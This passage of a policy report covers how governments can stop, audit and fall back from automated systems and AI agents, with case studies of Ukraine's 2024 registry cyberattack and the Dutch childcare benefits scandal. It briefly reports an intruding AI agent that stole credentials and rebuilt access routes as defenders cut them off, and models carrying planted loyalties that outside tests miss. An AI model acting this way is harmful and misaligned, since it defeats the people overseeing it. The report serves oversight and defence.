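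Other surveys found similar gaps, but their figures differ. Market Connections reports that 84 per cent have documented escalation policies. MeriTalk's *Agentic AI Is Moving Into Federal Workflows, but Readiness Gaps Remain* reports that only 35 per cent of 100 federal IT decision-makers surveyed had defined rules for human review or escalation, although 94 per cent called themselves prepared on security and oversight. The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Survey Finds Federal Agentic AI Trust Gap* reports that in a third survey, of 105 officials, 22 per cent said their organisations had not settled who is accountable when an agent causes an incident. These surveys are reasonable evidence that many officials' plans are incomplete, but none tested whether anyone could stop an agent.

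Telling an agent to stop is the weakest method, since it may misread the message, just as it may misread a limit in its instructions. In MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026), Felipe Fernandez, an executive at Fortinet Federal, recommends placing controls outside the agent and the model, with a gateway that can cut off access to resources. His company sells security products, but the advice makes sense whoever supplies the gateway. The officer's switch should withdraw the agent's credentials, so that registries and payment systems reject any further requests from it.

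The off switch has to withdraw all of an agent's access at once. The FedScoop opinion piece *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys* reports that during the July attack on Hugging Face, the AI platform, the intruding agent stole credentials and kept rebuilding its routes as defenders cut them off. It proposes giving agents credentials that expire quickly if their actions are reversible, and requiring tested procedures for revoking access before an agent may change important records.

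An abrupt stop also leaves work half done. The shared platform described earlier closes 50,000 cases a day, or about 35 a minute if it runs around the clock. If each case takes four minutes, about 140 are under way at any moment. An agent may have cancelled a woman's old award without creating the new one. Before staff restart anything, they need a list of these cases and must finish or reverse each one by hand.

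### A fallback that people have practised

A fallback is only useful if enough people can do the work, so planning starts with how many decisions are urgent. Suppose the housing agency receives 5,000 claims and changes a day. A clerk who spends ten minutes on each can handle 42 a day, so doing them all by hand would take about 120 clerks. If only 1,500 are urgent, because the household has no other income or faces eviction, 36 clerks can handle them. The other 3,500 people a day have to wait, but the agency can tell them so and keep their place in the queue.

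The clerks need information that doesn't depend on the failed system. An encrypted copy of the payment list, kept on a computer that never connects to the network, can hold each claimant's name, contact details, bank account and last payment. The agency should keep copies from several dates, since the newest may already contain the error, and test that the treasury accepts a payment file made from them. Because a copy could be stolen, it should hold only what the clerks need, and opening it should require two people.

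Printed serial numbers on paper forms help staff see which forms are missing and avoid entering the same claim twice when they enter the claims into the system later. Each form should record the evidence the clerk saw and the rule she applied, so that a reviewer can check the decision once the system is back.

Rehearsals should use real cases. Once a quarter, one office could work for a day without the system and compare its decisions with the system's afterwards. With 40 clerks, this would produce 1,680 independent decisions, more than enough for the random audit of 299 cases described earlier. It would also help staff keep skills they would otherwise lose. Planners should also switch off email and electronic door passes, because the Daejeon fire disabled both.

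All of this takes people, and governments usually automate to need fewer of them. After cuts at the US Agriculture Department, an IT official there said that keeping a human in the loop was untenable (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). At a conference that week, a US Customs and Border Protection official insisted that a person must always be in the loop, according to MeriTalk. The Agriculture Department may be realistic in thinking that people cannot supervise every step. But a department that cannot spare people to watch its AI agents will probably struggle to find people to replace them in an outage, and it should count that as a disadvantage of the cuts.

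### Ukraine's registers after the attack of December 2024

On 19 December 2024 a cyberattack disrupted the registers of Ukraine's Ministry of Justice, which runs about 60 state databases. The ministry then suspended all of them to avoid further damage (Bodnia, *Consequences of attack on state registers*). Ukrainian investigators blamed a hacker group affiliated with Russian military intelligence (Security Service of Ukraine, *SSU Cyber Security Department*).

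The shutdown affected many services outside the ministry. Diia, a government app with over 21 million users, suspended dozens of services that draw on the registers, including child benefit payments and business registration, according to The Record's *Ukraine’s state registers hit with one of Russia’s largest cyberattacks, officials say* (2024). People could not buy, sell or take long leases on property, because each deal needed the property register, as Baker McKenzie's *Ukraine* (2025) explains.

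Officials could still register births, marriages, divorces and deaths on paper, and notaries continued with work that needed no register check. But the minister, Olha Stefanishyna, said that officials would consider benefit applications based on these events only after the registers were working again, Bodnia reports. Parents could therefore have a valid birth certificate for their newborn and still have to wait for money that depended on it. A provisional payment based on the paper certificate would have spared them the wait at little risk.

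Engineers began rebuilding the infrastructure on 23 December and planned to validate the backups the next day, according to Romanenko (2024), in *Russia's biggest cyber attack on Ukraine*. The registers came back in this order:

| Date | What returned | Days after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 30 December | Powers of attorney, inheritance, and special notarial forms | 11 |
| 4 January | Births, marriages, divorces, name changes and deaths | 16 |
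| 9 January | Companies and other legal entities | 21 |
| 20 January | Property, debt enforcement, bankruptcy and the remaining registers | 32 |

Kryzhnyi's *Ukraine recovers key notarial registers affected by Russian cyberattack* (2024) gives the first date, and Ukrinform's *State registers fully restored following cyberattack, Ukrainian data remain intact* gives the next two. Interfax-Ukraine's *Work of Ministry of Justice's registers fully restored after Russian cyberattack* (2025) reports that on 20 January notaries still had only limited access to the property register while staff updated its data, and that links to the tax, pension and migration agencies were still resuming. The "restored" register was therefore running, but a buyer might still have had to wait.

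Officials had first estimated that restoring the most important registers would take two weeks. The work was difficult partly because the registers depend on one another. According to Komersant's *Ministry of Justice of Ukraine restores damaged state registers* (2024), a deputy minister said that engineers would restore them one by one but that it was better to launch them together. The ministry launched them in stages anyway, which let notaries and registrars start work sooner.

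The paper fallback worked well for civil records. Certificates issued on paper stayed valid (Mohylevets, *Large-scale cyberattack by the Russian Federation*). Staff cleared the paper backlog quickly and entered more than 36,000 records in the first five days after the register was restored (UNN, *All paper records entered into State Register of Civil Status Acts*). Notaries had five working days to record what they had done during the outage (Ukrinform, *Ukraine's Justice Ministry restores first three registers after Russian cyberattack*).

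It is much less clear how well the ministry checked the restored data. Officials repeatedly said that no data had been lost, but they published no detailed analysis of the incident (The Record, *Ukraine restores state registers after suspected Russian cyberattack*). Accounts of the damage also conflict. The hackers claimed to have deleted the databases and the backups in Poland. Petrenko's *Russians deleted one of Ukraine's most restricted registers in recent cyberattack* (2024) reports that former justice minister Denys Maliuska accepted that they had deleted registers but said that backups existed. Ihor Fris, a member of parliament, told Bodnia that the attack had damaged only the connections and access to the databases, not the databases themselves.

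Fris also said backups from 23:59 on 18 December had survived. They were only hours old, so they would have been excellent protection against the deletion. They offer less assurance against quiet changes, because Ukraine's security service believed the hackers had spent several months preparing. If someone had changed the recorded owner of a flat in November, the December backup would contain the false owner too. To rule this out, the ministry would have to compare the backup with copies from before the break-in and match every difference to an authorised change. It may have done this without saying so publicly.

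Paper documents were the main independent evidence. Fris said that if a record had changed, officials could restore it from documents that registrars and notaries kept. He advised people not to rush to check their entries, partly because too many requests at once might overload the system. The law firm Baker McKenzie advised property owners to check once access returned and to keep their title documents at hand. The firm's advice is better for detecting sabotage, since an owner may be the only person who would notice a wrong name. The ministry could have avoided an overload by asking people to check in stages, for example by month of birth.

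Recovery plans can easily overlook legal deadlines that depend on the registers. Fris pointed out that about 800,000 people had to file annual declarations of assets from 1 January, and that a false entry in a register could in theory expose an honest person to prosecution. He wanted the deadline extended to at least 90 days after the registers came back. Any agency that stops a registry should also pause the legal deadlines that rely on it.

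*Bezpečná obnova*, a guide from Slovakia's national cybersecurity response team, SK-CERT, describes how to restore a system carefully. Engineers build the new system on a separate network with nothing from the old one, reinstall clean software and use new passwords. They then check the restored data, even if they trust the backup. They check user accounts most carefully because an intruder could return through them.

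In April 2025 Ukraine's national cybersecurity centre decided that the state must keep backups inside the country, but not only there, and that the companies and agencies that store its data must be audited (National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Cyberattack on the Ministry of Justice and «Ukrzaliznytsia», Ukraine’s Digital Sovereignty* (2025)). Copies at home are under the state's legal control, and copies abroad are safer from missiles in a war, so Ukraine has good reason to keep both.

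### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Ukraine could restore its registers in a month because it had copies of the correct records. Redress for a family given a false debt is slower than technical recovery because no record shows how the family would have lived without the debt.

For years the Dutch tax authority demanded that parents repay childcare benefit, often a whole year's worth, because of small errors in their paperwork. It treated many of them as fraudsters and used a risk-scoring model to help choose whom to investigate. About 69,000 people had applied for redress by the end of 2023, and the authorities recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims. Each victim gets back the money wrongly taken and receives at least €30,000, help with debts and free legal aid, according to the Dutch government statement *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (Rijksoverheid,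 2026).

Parents had received an average of over €40,000 after their main assessment, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). For 43,000 parents, that comes to at least €1.7 billion. The full cost is higher because this total excludes compensation for further losses, help with debts, and staff costs.

The tax authority could put a family in debt with a single letter, but compensating families has taken years. The government finished the last main assessments by February 2026. Parents who had also lost a home, a job or their health could then apply for extra compensation. By March, about 19,000 had applied and 3,300 had received it. The government hopes to make every parent with such losses an offer by the end of 2027, at least seven years after it halted the intensive checks.

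Compensation has taken so long mainly because the authority harmed families in bulk but is compensating them one at a time. Its records show what it took from each parent but not whether she lost her house because of the debt, so she has to explain that and an official has to judge it. About 9,000 parents were waiting for a committee that assesses actual losses, and the government calculated that helping them all would take 15 years, which implies about 600 parents a year. The government asked them to switch to one of two quicker routes that use standard amounts.

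The government caused further delay by making parents deal with a different desk for each issue. In February about 7,400 parents had objections pending against their main assessment, and some did not want to sign a settlement for their other losses until officials had decided the objection. Officials also had to examine about 26,000 applications from people they did not recognise as victims. In October 2026 the government was still sending parliament a bill to clarify the steps, deadlines and support, according to Enneking (2026), in *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*.

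Four in five parents also choose the slower of the two routes, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*. The faster route is a website where they list their losses and can get an offer within a month. The slower one is a foundation, known as SGH, where they tell their story to a person first, which takes about three months. It is understandable that parents might want to be heard by someone outside the official system that treated them as fraudsters. Moinat (2026) puts the wait before SGH takes up a claim at 180 days in *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*, a parliamentary question based on a newspaper report.

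SGH handles about 300 claims a month, and the responsible minister, Sandra Palmen, has said it needs to handle at least 675 to meet the 2027 target. Over the 15 months from October 2026, SGH would decide 4,500 claims at the current rate and 10,125 at the target rate. If the current rate didn't change, more than 5,600 parents would still be waiting for an offer at the deadline.

An agency could avoid much of this delay by paying in stages. It would first refund everyone it can identify from its own records, without asking them to apply. It would then add a fixed sum for distress, and assess individual losses only for people who claim more. If a full assessment takes 20 hours, 43,000 of them would take 860,000 hours, which is a year's work for about 540 people. Fixed payments, at one hour each, would be a year's work for 27. Fixed sums pay some people too much and others too little, so individual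 assessment has to remain available, but most people would not have to wait for it.

### Who checks the operators

An agency that runs an automated authority has reasons to conceal its failures. It may have promised savings, and admitting an error can leave it with a large bill for redress. Its officials often choose the auditor, control the logs and decide what the public hears. In Ukraine, the state enterprise that operated the registers had its first audit only after the attack, according to Interfax-Ukraine.

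The US executive branch has a similar conflict of interest because it both buys AI models and tests them. The Foundation for American Innovation accepts that the executive has good reason to check whether a model secretly favours its developer or a foreign state, but not whether it favours the executive itself. Testing can make the problem worse, because a developer that needs government contracts learns from the tests which behaviour officials like. The foundation describes a bad incentive but gives no example of a US agency planting a loyalty in a model.

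The foundation suggests that Congress assign the testing to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal bodies for Congress, or to a similarly independent new body. The evaluator would have a legal right to test the models that government uses, would report to Congress and would publish results where possible. Independent researchers could start now on the commercial models that congressional offices already use. They could test these models only from the outside unless the companies granted more access, and the audits described earlier suggest that outside testing often misses planted behaviour.

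Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* proposes continuous checks as well. Agencies would have to log all their use of AI and keep the logs as official records. The logs matter because some government contracts forbid AI companies to keep any data, so the companies cannot later reconstruct what happened. Software would also report suspicious behaviour by AI systems directly to a court or a congressional committee, and whistleblowers in national security would be free to speak to Congress.

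Secrecy is the most serious objection to outside audits. Military and intelligence agencies cannot publish how their systems work, and publishing a detailed audit of a fraud model would help criminals. These risks justify limiting who reads a report, but someone other than the operator should still do the checking. Auditors with security clearance can report in private to a committee or a judge, as already happens with some surveillance. The public then has to trust that committee, which may lack the skill or the will to object. A benefits agency has a much weaker case for secrecy, and can publish its error rates and audit results while keeping its exact alarm limits confidential.

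Another objection is that safeguards cost money and cause delay. Forethought accepts that some of its rules may slow the adoption of AI, and considers this a real drawback when foreign rivals face no such limits. For benefits, the direct cost of basic checks is modest. Two thousand careful one-hour reviews at €100 an hour would cost €200,000. Administering the Dutch benefits system is expected to cost €389 million in 2026, so the reviews would add about 0.05 per cent. Testing a large AI model for planted behaviour costs far more and gives less certain results, so there is good reason to do it once for all agencies.

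An independent auditor with full access to a model and its training data could, if dishonest, steal them or learn how to evade the tests. The auditor should therefore be able to inspect and copy but not change anything, and should answer to more than one party in the legislature. It also needs a budget that the audited agencies cannot cut.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some of these safeguards in AI systems it classes as high-risk. These systems include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits, and those that sort emergency calls or dispatch ambulances.

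Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or similar procedure. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the system. Under Article 26, the authority that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the authority has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the regulator.

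Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. An authority that identifies one must immediately inform the supplier and then the regulator. Under Article 73, the supplier has at most 15 days to report the incident, 10 if someone has died, and 2 for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. OpenAI took 29 days to tell anyone about the Medicare intrusion, which would have been far too long under such a rule. But the duty does little about a failure that nobody has noticed, because the period starts only when the supplier learns of the incident.

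The EU AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as benefits and emergency dispatch, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

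The Act covers only AI, and its definition is not meant to include programs that merely carry out rules written by people. It would normally cover a fraud score but probably not an income-averaging formula like Robodebt's, however many people the formula harmed. A government that wants a stop button and a reporting deadline for rule-based systems therefore has to write them into its own law.
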